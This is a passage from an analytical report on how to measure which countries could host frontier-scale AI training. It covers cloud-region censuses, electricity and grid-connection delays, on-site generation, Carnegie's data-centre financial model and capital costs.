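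The OECD has since automated the count for its online dashboard. Software queries the providers' systems and records the chips offered in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region that may hold one or more data centres. The OECD then classes each zone by its best chip as suitable for training, for fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with further training), only for running models, or for no AI work. Counting by zone and updating regularly are improvements, but three features of the dashboard can mislead readers interested in frontier training.

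The dashboard covers Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, Exoscale, Google, Microsoft and Tencent. Huawei, which both censuses covered, is due to be added later, as are Oracle and CoreWeave, two American companies that rent out AI computing. Until then, the dashboard probably understates the position of China and of any country where one of these three companies has the best chips.

The top class also covers a wide range of chips, from Nvidia's B300, a recent chip built for AI, to the A100 from 2020 and the A40, which Nvidia designed largely for graphics. A zone with any of these chips counts as capable of training, which is accurate for small models.

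Finally, the OECD calculates a country's share in each class from that country's own total:

```
share = the country's zones in a class / all the country's zones
```

The share of a country's cloud zones that offer AI chips describes the mix of its cloud services and can't be used to rank countries by capacity. A country with one zone would score 100% if that zone offered A100s, while a country with twenty zones, ten of them full of B300s, would score 50%. This limitation matters for the wider AI index that the OECD published in February 2026, because the OECD planned to use its cloud data as an input.

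### Availability without quantity

The count includes any region where customers can rent a suitable chip, so a region with eight H100s counts as much as one with 80,000. But a 90-day frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 A100s, since an A100 is about a third as fast. The 2023 census also did not record the largest cluster a customer could rent, so even a large number of chips in one region might not be usable together.

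The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said the number of GPUs probably varies a great deal between regions and providers. In some regions, only a few customers can use GPUs at once, or only models of limited size can be trained in a reasonable time. Providers treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts was willing or able to supply any.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge all this but argue that quantities would "more likely amplify" the main patterns than challenge them, because the experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, though Chinese regions might hold extra V100s to make up for the chip's lower speed. The argument relied on expert opinion, but later data support it for the two largest countries. In the March 2025 cluster dataset, American systems were 4.8 times as powerful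 as Chinese ones. In the census a few months earlier, American regions with AI chips outnumbered Chinese ones by only 26 to 22, and in 2023 China had led 27 to 22, mostly with V100s.

The argument is weaker for other countries because it assumes that countries with more cloud regions, or better chips, also have more chips. That assumption often fails where one very large site can greatly change a country's position.

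### Chips that customers cannot rent

The censuses cover only what these providers offer to the public, so they leave out government supercomputers and clusters that companies keep for their own use. The 2023 census also left out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues think are probably a significant fraction of all AI computing.

Counting cloud regions can greatly understate a small country's computing capacity, as it did for Finland. Finland belonged to the Compute Desert in 2023 because its only cloud region had no GPUs. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say LUMI could be a serious alternative to commercial clouds for developing AI.

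The gap is even wider at the frontier, where a complete and accurate census of cloud regions could still miss most of the computing at the world's largest sites. Of the five largest AI sites that Epoch AI listed at the end of November 2026, three belong to companies outside both censuses: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus and Oracle's site at Abilene. Amazon owns a fourth, New Carlisle, but Anthropic was the site's only listed user in June, so most of its chips were presumably not for rent to anyone else.

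Undercounting is a particular problem where owners have reasons to hide their chips. As TIME pointed out in its report on the first census, the lack of H100 regions in China did not mean that China had no H100s, only that cloud companies did not advertise any there. One interviewed expert suggested that smuggled chips would go to private clusters, because a public provider caught with them could lose the ability to buy legal chips too. A state secretly preparing a training run outside an international agreement would have the same reason to keep its accelerators off a public price list.

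### Countries that the count misjudged

The European Union had 27 regions with AI chips at the end of 2024, one more than the United States. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. European customers can rent accelerators in many places, but a large number of small regions is not equivalent to one large site.

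Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in the Compute North in 2023, but Carnegie lists them among the US allies with no major publicly known AI site in operation. South Korea had four GPU regions, as many as Japan, which is consistent with its AI computing being spread over a few mixed-use campuses.

Errors in the other direction may matter more for an agreement on frontier AI. Malaysia had one region with V100s in October 2023, but by the end of 2024 its Nusajaya site was just large enough for a training run at the low end of the frontier. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert in 2023 and later became the location of Stargate UAE, one of the largest sites planned outside the United States. Based on the census, an analyst trying to predict where frontier-scale sites would appear would have had more reason to watch Italy than either country.

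Region counts also change far more slowly than computing power. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six major providers increased their number of regions by 7% in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024, with Mexico and Indonesia each gaining two. At its recent pace, the record for computing power at one site more than triples in a year. Most of that growth happens inside existing regions or at private sites, so counting regions misses it.

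### Commercial availability and legal jurisdiction

The censuses are good evidence of what an ordinary customer can rent and how far away it is. The NZ Herald describes Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages. Qhala has no suitable computing nearby, so it rents from data centres outside Africa. Its staff concentrate their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. A new region in Nairobi with a few hundred accelerators would be a real improvement for a company like this, but far too small for frontier training.

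Region counts also show where a government could apply its laws to cloud providers. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a state can enforce compliance when the infrastructure is on its territory. The state could, for example, require a developer to submit its data and algorithms for an audit before training at a local data centre. This authority does not depend on exact quantities, so a record of which chips are present is more useful for identifying it than for estimating capacity. The number of chips still determines how much a government's rules matter, because a developer that dislikes them can train elsewhere.

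A government can claim jurisdiction over its own companies' activities abroad as well as over activities in its territory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) criticises several earlier studies, including the 2023 census, for treating a data centre's location as a sign of national control without examining these other claims to jurisdiction. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had named the nationality of providers as a subject for future research, and the 2025 census covered it.

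To study the same question, Richardson and colleagues searched for data centres, supercomputers and government-backed clouds in 193 countries, and by late 2024 had recorded 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of these projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value, a rough proxy they used for computing power. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects with no identified operator made up 36% of the total value, so the true American share could be well above 48%. The census figure of 59% is compatible with this, although it measures the share of regions rather than of investment.

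If a state were outside an agreement that included the United States, the US government could order American companies to refuse certain training runs in that state's territory, including runs on chips that it had allowed them to export years earlier. Counting only investment with an American or Chinese operator, Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American companies accounted for all of it and eight where Chinese companies did. In those eight, which include Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, the United States would have to rely on its control of chip supplies or on China's cooperation.

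Legal authority over an operator does not guarantee control of its machines. Richardson and colleagues note that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A host government could order the same company to keep the data centre running, or could take over the facility itself.

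## Electricity supply and the time needed to connect it

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP draws about 45 MW and uses about 0.1 TWh of electricity (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours). A run ten times larger uses about 1 TWh. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Most industrial countries generate many times the electricity such a run needs. Delivering several hundred megawatts to one site within two years is much harder, and the usual measures of a country's energy strength are poor predictors of whether it can do so.

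### Generation, spare capacity and price

Total electricity generation is the easiest measure to find because statistical agencies publish it every year. But it is an annual sum that includes electricity homes and factories already use, whereas a training site needs a steady supply in one place.

A country's export surplus is a better measure because it leaves out domestic use. France had net exports of 89 TWh in 2024, the most in Europe. *Great Power Competition*, a survey by McGeady and Riess for the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that a 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity would use about 6 TWh a year, so France exports enough for about 14 such sites. But other countries depend on those exports, and the total does not show whether the power lines near a given site could carry another gigawatt. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026)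 for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the French government has identified four sites near power stations, with the promise of "almost immediate grid connection".

Grid operators build for the hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate some 110 GW of new data centres if those could reduce their demand on the grid 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Any estimate of a country's spare capacity therefore depends on whether new customers need full power when demand peaks. A training run can save its progress and pause more easily than a cloud service can, so a state that accepted interruptions to training would have more usable power than a conventional estimate suggests.

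The price of electricity matters fairly little because it is small compared with the revenue a site can earn. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US figure that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, 100 MW costs about $66 million a year. A 100 MW site full of recent Nvidia chips would at first earn nearly $200 million a month. At British industrial prices, which are about three times American ones, a year's electricity would still cost only about one month's revenue. A low price also does not guarantee that a site can get a connection.

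### Existing data centres and connection queues

Some analysts look at the share of a country's electricity that data centres already use. A high share shows that the country has attracted data centres, but it can also mean the grid has little room for more. In Ireland the share rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. McGeady and Riess report that fears of blackouts then led the grid operator to pause approvals for new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Germany has a similar problem in Frankfurt, where existing cloud data centres use much of the local grid's capacity.

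The waiting time for a grid connection is a more direct measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these figures from the IEA and local reporting:

| Reported wait for a new data centre | Places |
|---|---|
| 1–3 years | United States as a whole |
| More than 2 years | Queensland in Australia |
| Under 3 years | Italy, Malaysia |
| 3 years | California |
| 3–5 years | Spain |
| More than 5 years | Kanto region of Japan |
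| 5–7 years | United Kingdom |
| Up to 7 years | Germany, northern Virginia |
| Up to 10 years | Netherlands |

National averages can hide much longer local waits. In northern Virginia, the wait is at least twice as long as the longest in the US range. Sources also disagree about the average. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that the American wait rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, partly because requests for data centre power are now so large. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build the data centre itself. The longer estimates probably describe very large sites in busy regions, which are the relevant sites for frontier training.

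Queues also contain projects that nobody will build, because developers file speculative requests or ask for the same power in several places. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay. The IEA finds that planned projects in Europe equal about 130% of installed capacity, but it expects capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030, partly because of grid congestion.

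A short wait for a grid connection is not enough to attract a large site. Italy and Malaysia both have waits of under three years, but only Malaysia has a major publicly known AI site in operation.

### Why a large grid may have no room at one site

To use power from a distant plant, a data centre needs lines with spare capacity along the whole route and transformers to lower the voltage at the end. It also needs a utility and a regulator willing to approve the connection. If any of these is missing, the data centre can't use the plant's power, however much electricity the country generates.

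Grid equipment takes years to obtain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer in North America now averages more than two years and can reach five. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the wait was one year. Manufacturers build each transformer to order, and skilled workers are scarce. New transmission lines take even longer. The United States built an average of 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016, but only 700 a year between 2017 and 2021. A typical line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes routinely add years. In South Korea, the line from the east coast to the capital region is eight years behind its original completion date of 2019.

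The delay can be longer where the local grid also lacks generation. In 2024 the median new American power project above 20 MW waited 30 months for approval to connect and another 35 months to start operating. If a utility had to wait for such a project before serving a 450 MW data centre, the data centre could not open for more than five years. That is far outside the two-year horizon for judging which countries could soon host a frontier run, even though 450 MW is a tiny share of American capacity.

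Data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year while the grid is growing by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Companies rarely build in remote places, where they could avoid crowded grids. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows that 19 of 21 large AI sites being built in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

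### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the queue by generating electricity at the data centre, which is called behind-the-meter power. Most such projects burn natural gas in turbines or large piston engines. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee used about 460 MW of turbines before it received a 150 MW grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that American projects relying mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months from the start to the first operating phase, compared with 25 months for projects relying on the grid.

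On-site power has its own delays and costs. A gas plant at a data centre has no wider grid to support it when a generator fails or the chips' demand jumps, so developers must install spare capacity. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. Large turbines now take at least two to three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site electricity also usually costs more than grid power. Most operators therefore describe their gas plants as temporary until they get a grid connection, although BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that owners may find it profitable to keep running them for much longer.

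Analysts disagree about how far this solution can scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it works well for hundreds of megawatts but would be difficult for the largest sites. The IEA doubts that it is clearly faster for data centres at scale, given the shortage of turbines. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, finds that new suppliers have made the shortage far easier to overcome than many had feared. Its best example is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which has 1.4 GW of computing capacity and no grid connection. SemiAnalysis reported that the campus was about to start operating on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW in total. That is about 50% more than the computing equipment needs, which is within the IEA's range. If the campus runs reliably, it will show that a gigawatt-scale site can operate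 without spare grid capacity.

Announced projects are poor evidence of what on-site power can deliver. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 American data centres that planned about 90 GW of their own generation. Cleanview, the data company Thomas runs, found in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* that developers had finished only four such data centres in 18 months, with a combined 2 GW. One of the largest proposals, Fermi America's Project Matador, had shown no noticeable construction for months because the company could not raise the money without a tenant.

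### Carnegie's model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the delay that remains after all these choices "time to power". They measure it from when a project has its major permits and a settled power source to when its first chips run. To find out how much this delay matters to companies, they built a financial model of the same data centre in ten countries: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United States, Canada, India, Australia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

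The data centre is a new 100 MW site that belongs to a hyperscaler, which pays for it from its own profits. It uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. For each country the model includes:

- **Capital costs:** chips and servers, construction, electrical systems, cooling and any on-site power plant. An international index of construction costs supplies the differences between countries.
- **Running costs:** electricity, maintenance and staff.
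- **Tax:** corporate tax, depreciation rules and local incentives.
- **Revenue:** $10 per GB200 per hour at first, with the chips in use 70% of the time. The price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.
- **Time:** the months to first operation, followed by a year in which the site builds up to full capacity.

Revenue is the same in every country, so only costs, taxes and timing can separate them. The model then adds up twelve years of operation and an estimate of what the site is worth afterwards:

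```
life-cycle value = sum of (after-tax cash flow in year t / 1.06^t)
                   + (8 × average yearly EBITDA) / 1.06^T
```

Cash flow is revenue minus spending, and EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. T is the year the twelve-year period ends. Dividing by powers of 1.06 discounts later money by 6% a year, roughly what large technology companies pay for capital after inflation.

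Phillips-Robins and colleagues run the model twice for each country. In one scenario the owner uses gas turbines or engines until the grid connection is ready, and in the other the site stays idle until then. The published results are the average of the two. The American site has a life-cycle value of about $10 billion, and the model shows how much of it various changes would remove:

| Change to the American site | Value lost |
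|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Turbine price doubles (on-site power only) | $168 million |

A one-year delay therefore costs a company more than doubling its electricity price would. Nearly all of this cost comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, delaying the whole $10 billion by a year would reduce its present value by $566 million. The cost is probably higher for a company that trains its own models, since a late data centre can also delay a model and lose the company customers.

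But the comparison with electricity depends on how profitable the site is. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue reduces the value at the same rate, earning 11% less than assumed would reduce the cost of a one-year delay to about $440 million, the same as the cost of doubling the electricity price. Nobody can forecast chip rental prices over twelve years to within 11%, so it is safer to conclude only that a year's delay and a doubling of electricity prices cause losses of similar size. Time is still the better indicator, because delays of more than a year are common.

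### How timelines change the ranking

The estimated time to power is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. The United Arab Emirates ranks first for life-cycle value, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The countries near the top are close enough together for a change of a year or less to reorder them:

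| Scenario | Rank out of ten |
|---|---|
| United States, default | 2nd |
| United States, nine months faster | 1st |
| United States, one year slower | 5th |
| India, default | 5th |
| India, one year faster | 2nd |

The recent war in the Gulf could cause a delay of a year and a half, which would drop the United Arab Emirates to fourth.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the Emirati lead largely to speed, but speed seems to explain only about a third of it in the model. A three-month delay reduces the American site's value by about 1.8%, so the two-month gap between the countries should account for a little over 1%. The rest must come from costs, taxes or the model's rounding to whole years. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100 MW site would cost about the same in both countries, though it did not include differences in grid connection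 time.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that revenue is the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked rental prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips and found that prices in most of the ten countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. If that premium applied to the whole site and lasted, it would raise the value by more than a third, far more than South Korea loses by being 16 months slower than the United States. They acknowledge that South Korea may be more competitive than its rank suggests, although the premium could disappear as companies build more there.

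The time estimates depend partly on judgement. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues took averages of 13 and 25 months from 20 large projects in Epoch AI's database. They raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. The published figure of 24 months is the midpoint of the raised averages. They have moderate-to-high confidence in that figure but only moderate-to-low confidence in those for other countries. The estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects, and the Emirati estimate relies largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction.

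### Abilene and Mumbai

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use two sites to illustrate the gap between countries. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had its first phase of 147 MW running within 13 months. The data centre operator Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai.

This comparison overstates the gap, because Colt's six years begin with the purchase of the land. The Mumbai project took about three and a half years on the model's usual definition, which starts at the announcement or the start of construction. Elsewhere, the study gives Abilene's time as 16 months from the start of construction, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months from the start of work on the buildings. Mumbai therefore took about three times as long as Abilene on similar definitions.

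Some of this variation comes from how outsiders date a site. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. If it has no direct evidence of operation, it assumes that chips start running 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the cooling and power equipment is not yet in place. Some companies also call a site "operational" when the building first draws power, while others wait until the computers come online. Differences of two or three months between countries therefore mean little, but the 18-month difference between the United States and Germany is probably real.

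Abilene was fast partly because of its power supply and its regulator. The site's operator applied to a Texas agency on 11 January 2025 for a permit to run ten gas turbines and received it on 22 January.

Time to power excludes the period before a project's official start, which lasted two and a half years for Colt's Mumbai project. This period covers the search for a site, early planning and the first permits. These steps are hard to observe, and specialist firms often complete them before selling the site to a technology company. In a country without such firms, or without sites ready for sale, the full wait could be years longer than the published figure.

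### Larger sites and missing countries

A country that can connect 100 MW quickly could host a training run at the low end of the frontier. At Abilene's efficiency, 100 MW would run about 125,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^27 in under eight months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, however, describe 100 MW as no longer large enough for frontier training, and the largest sites have more than ten times as much power.

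According to the paper, its financial results also hold for a 1 GW site because most costs rise in proportion to size. Connection times probably do not rise proportionally, since many grids could supply 100 MW without new lines or power plants, but 1 GW is the output of a typical nuclear plant. In Northumberland, England, the developer of a 720 MW data centre expects to open it in 2030 and finish it in 2036.

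The ten ranked countries do not include China or Saudi Arabia, a serious gap for anyone using the ranking to assess frontier training. China's electricity generation grew from a third of the American level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times that level in 2024. According to the IEA, the Chinese government approved nearly 100 GW of coal-fired plants in 2024. ChinaTalk puts the number of H100-equivalents in China at 1.8 million. If they all needed as much power as those at Huawei's Horinger site, they would draw just under 4 GW, less than 4% of the coal capacity approved that year. These figures do not show how long a Chinese data centre waits for a connection, but they support the view of Phillips-Robins and colleagues that China has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly make, so its limit is the supply of chips.

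The Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates has a capacity of 5.6 GW and supplies a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The country's average supply is therefore at most about 22 GW. A 200 MW site would need about 1% of that, but the full 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi would need more than a fifth. McGeady and Riess list new power projects of similar size to the campus: 5 GW of gas and 1 GW of solar with storage.

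The Emirati advantage is as much political as physical. Officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first, while an American project may need agreement from several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Karen Young of Columbia University told the business magazine MEED that power plants are easier to permit and build in the Emirates because a small group controls the money and the decisions. Building this quickly risks outages if planners do not strengthen the grid in time. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will be an early test. Informa Connect reports that by October 2025 its builders had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and planned to bring the 200 MW online in 2026.

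### Investors and determined governments

Carnegie's model measures how attractive a country is to a profit-seeking company. A government that wanted a training run for military or political reasons would not base its decision on the rental price of a GB200 in 2035. It could move the site to the front of the grid connection queue, take power from a factory that is already connected, or ignore its own environmental rules. Even xAI, a private company, ran turbines at Colossus before it had formal air permits.

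Generating power on site makes it easier to supply a training run of this size. With the IEA's allowance for extra capacity, a 45 MW site would need 59 to 77 MW of generation, or 14 to 18 engines of the kind at OpenAI's Texas campus. If the government spread the same run over a year, four or five engines would be enough. A low position in Carnegie's ranking is therefore weak evidence that a state outside an agreement on frontier AI could not power such a run.

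A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need 138 to 180 such engines and a large, steady supply of gas. Several manufacturers make suitable engines, so a cut-off of power equipment would be harder to enforce than one of advanced accelerators.

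## Capital, construction cost and announced investment

Most of the money for a training site goes to computing hardware, so a country's ability to pay seems an obvious indicator. Figures for AI investment are easy to find, but some measure an investor's assets, while others measure its announced spending, its signed commitments or completed construction.

### What a frontier-scale cluster costs

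Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and land, buildings and electrical equipment for most of the rest. Other estimates range from $35 billion (the research firm Bernstein) to $60 billion (Nvidia), according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspects that Nvidia's figure assumes later, more expensive chips. The chairman of Foxconn, a company that assembles AI servers, puts the cost with that newer generation at $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

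Cost per gigawatt is a poor guide to the cost of computing power, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates both cost and computing power for one site. The first 200 MW would cost $7.6 billion and hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about $30,000 for each. The full gigawatt, with newer chips arriving up to January 2028, would cost $37.9 billion for 2 million, or about $19,000 each. At $30,000, the clusters for runs of different sizes would cost roughly:

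| Size of run (FLOP) | Finished in 90 days | Finished in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $1 billion | $240 million |
| 10^27 | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |

These sums include the building but not the computing for experiments. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip. At the price used in the table, the four sites that Anthropic alone was using in June 2026 would cost about $40 billion.

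Using a cluster for three months costs far less than building one. Epoch AI models a 1 GW American site and spreads the price of chips and buildings over their working lives, which gives a total cost of $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, 32,000 H100-equivalents need about 26 MW, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $54 million in depreciation and running costs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost ten times as much. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI ambitions, puts the cost of whole training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027.

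A developer that can rent chips needs much less money than one that has to buy them. A state outside an agreement on frontier AI might find nobody willing to rent to it, and would then have to pay for the whole cluster.

### Companies, governments and state funds

Four American companies spend more on computing than any government openly does. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The total was over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is about $2.3 billion a day, enough to pay for a $1 billion cluster about every ten hours. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

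Public spending is tiny by comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from the US government over the twelve years to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in contracts from European governments. Google now spends more than the European total in a week. Ranking countries by their governments' AI budgets would therefore miss nearly everything that makes the United States the leading host.

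Gulf states are the main exception, because their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) can invest sums closer to a hyperscaler's. NYU DRI's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* describes a $20 billion joint venture between Qatar's fund and the asset manager Brookfield. Kuwait's fund has joined a partnership of BlackRock and Microsoft that hopes to invest up to $100 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped launch that partnership in 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, and is also an investor in the American Stargate project.

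The amounts look comparable until one asks what stage each has reached:

| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock–Microsoft partnership | $100 billion | Target |
| Stargate in the United States | $500 billion | Plan announced in January 2025 |
| Qatar–Brookfield venture | $20 billion | Agreement signed |
| Google's future purchases | $924 billion | Commitments signed, to be paid over several years |
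| Four hyperscalers, January to September 2026 | $515 billion | Spent |

Even the last row does not measure finished data centres. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. Microsoft had the money, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes the company's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

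None of these figures shows which country will host the chips, either, because hyperscalers report spending for the whole company and wealth funds often invest abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American technology, including Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That money adds to American hosting capacity, but a ranking of national investment might credit it to the Emirates.

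### Why cheap electricity attracts so little investment

If capital can move so freely, one might expect it to go where computing is cheapest to produce. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, explains why it mostly does not. The paper contains a trade model of 85 countries, each of which can produce computing from electricity, hardware and data centre buildings, up to a limit on its capacity. Buyers can purchase from any country and compare prices. In simplified form:

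```
price to a buyer = production cost + cost of distance + sovereignty premium
```

The cost of distance comes from network delay. It applies when people use a finished model, but Lokshin treats training as work that a buyer can send anywhere. The sovereignty premium is the extra cost that comes from distrust between a particular buyer's country and a particular host. A buyer might worry, for instance, that the host government will read its data or change the rules after a contract is signed. Lokshin also replaces subsidised electricity prices with prices that cover the cost of supply, because subsidies can make a country look like a cheaper producer than it is.

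Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing in the model, and it costs about the same everywhere. Electricity, cooling and construction therefore have little effect on the total, and production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers. But if one of them can produce computing for 100 and a buyer's own country can produce it for 115, a sovereignty premium of 15 is enough to keep the buyer at home. When the model also includes premiums for distrust, the developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to OECD members.

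The cost of capital has a similar effect. Lenders and shareholders expect a higher return in a country they consider risky, and the owner has to earn that return on expensive hardware that wears out quickly. Lokshin compares a hyperscaler from an OECD country with a local operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points higher. The gap adds about $0.29 to the local operator's cost per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour), roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

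A standard formula for spreading a purchase over its useful life shows where such a number comes from:

```
yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)
```

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years in use. For $30,000 of equipment that lasts five years, the yearly cost is about $7,100 at 6% and $9,200 at 16%. The difference is $0.23 per hour of the year, or $0.29 per paid hour if customers pay for 80% of the hours. The higher rate makes the equipment 29% more expensive to own, which is more than the entire spread in production costs.

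Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of installed data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Even if the country filled all 5 MW with H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than two years. Among developing economies, Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most investment, and all three are in the middle of the cost ranking. Lokshin concludes that a lack of credibility holds back cheap producers. By credibility he means enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments.

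The model's results are more precise than its inputs justify. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) describes the installed capacity figures as estimates based on industry data. The index of grid reliability combines a governance score with Lokshin's own rating of each grid and an adjustment for sanctions. Hardware's share of the cost could also be lower than 90%. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about lifespans, finance and electricity, hardware makes up about three-quarters of the yearly cost when $30 billion is spent on hardware and $14 billion on other construction. A lower share would leave more room for national differences, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment study separately found that differences in land and labour costs have little effect, and that subsidies must be very large to matter much.

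The assumption of a single world price for hardware fails for countries under export controls. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the US government took a 25% cut, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* could not establish what Chinese customers would pay. Armenia is a different kind of exception, because few analysts would have picked it out based on its wealth or cost of capital. Lokshin reports that a $4 billion project there is installing 50,000 GPUs. In a single cluster, they would be enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

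The model is about exports, so it applies best to a country that hopes to attract foreign companies. A government that trains an AI model for itself is both the buyer and the host. It pays no sovereignty premium, and it doesn't have to borrow at a local company's interest rate.

### Costs in the United States and the Emirates

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated similar total costs for a 100 MW data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which fits Lokshin's narrow cost spread. Energy is cheaper in the United States, despite the Gulf's oil and gas, and the country also has a better climate for cooling and an established data centre industry. Construction costs less in the Emirates, and permits cause fewer delays. GovAI calls the estimates provisional because little public data exists and nobody had yet built a site of that size in the Emirates.

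American companies must therefore have other reasons to go there. GovAI suggests subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, business that an investment might lead to, and insurance against delays at home. It inferred these motives from the lack of a cost advantage and did not establish which of them matter. The Emirati promise to invest in American data centres is some evidence for the business motive, and the high cost of delay in Carnegie's model points towards the insurance motive. Construction cost data would not show which reason matters most.

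### National AI projects

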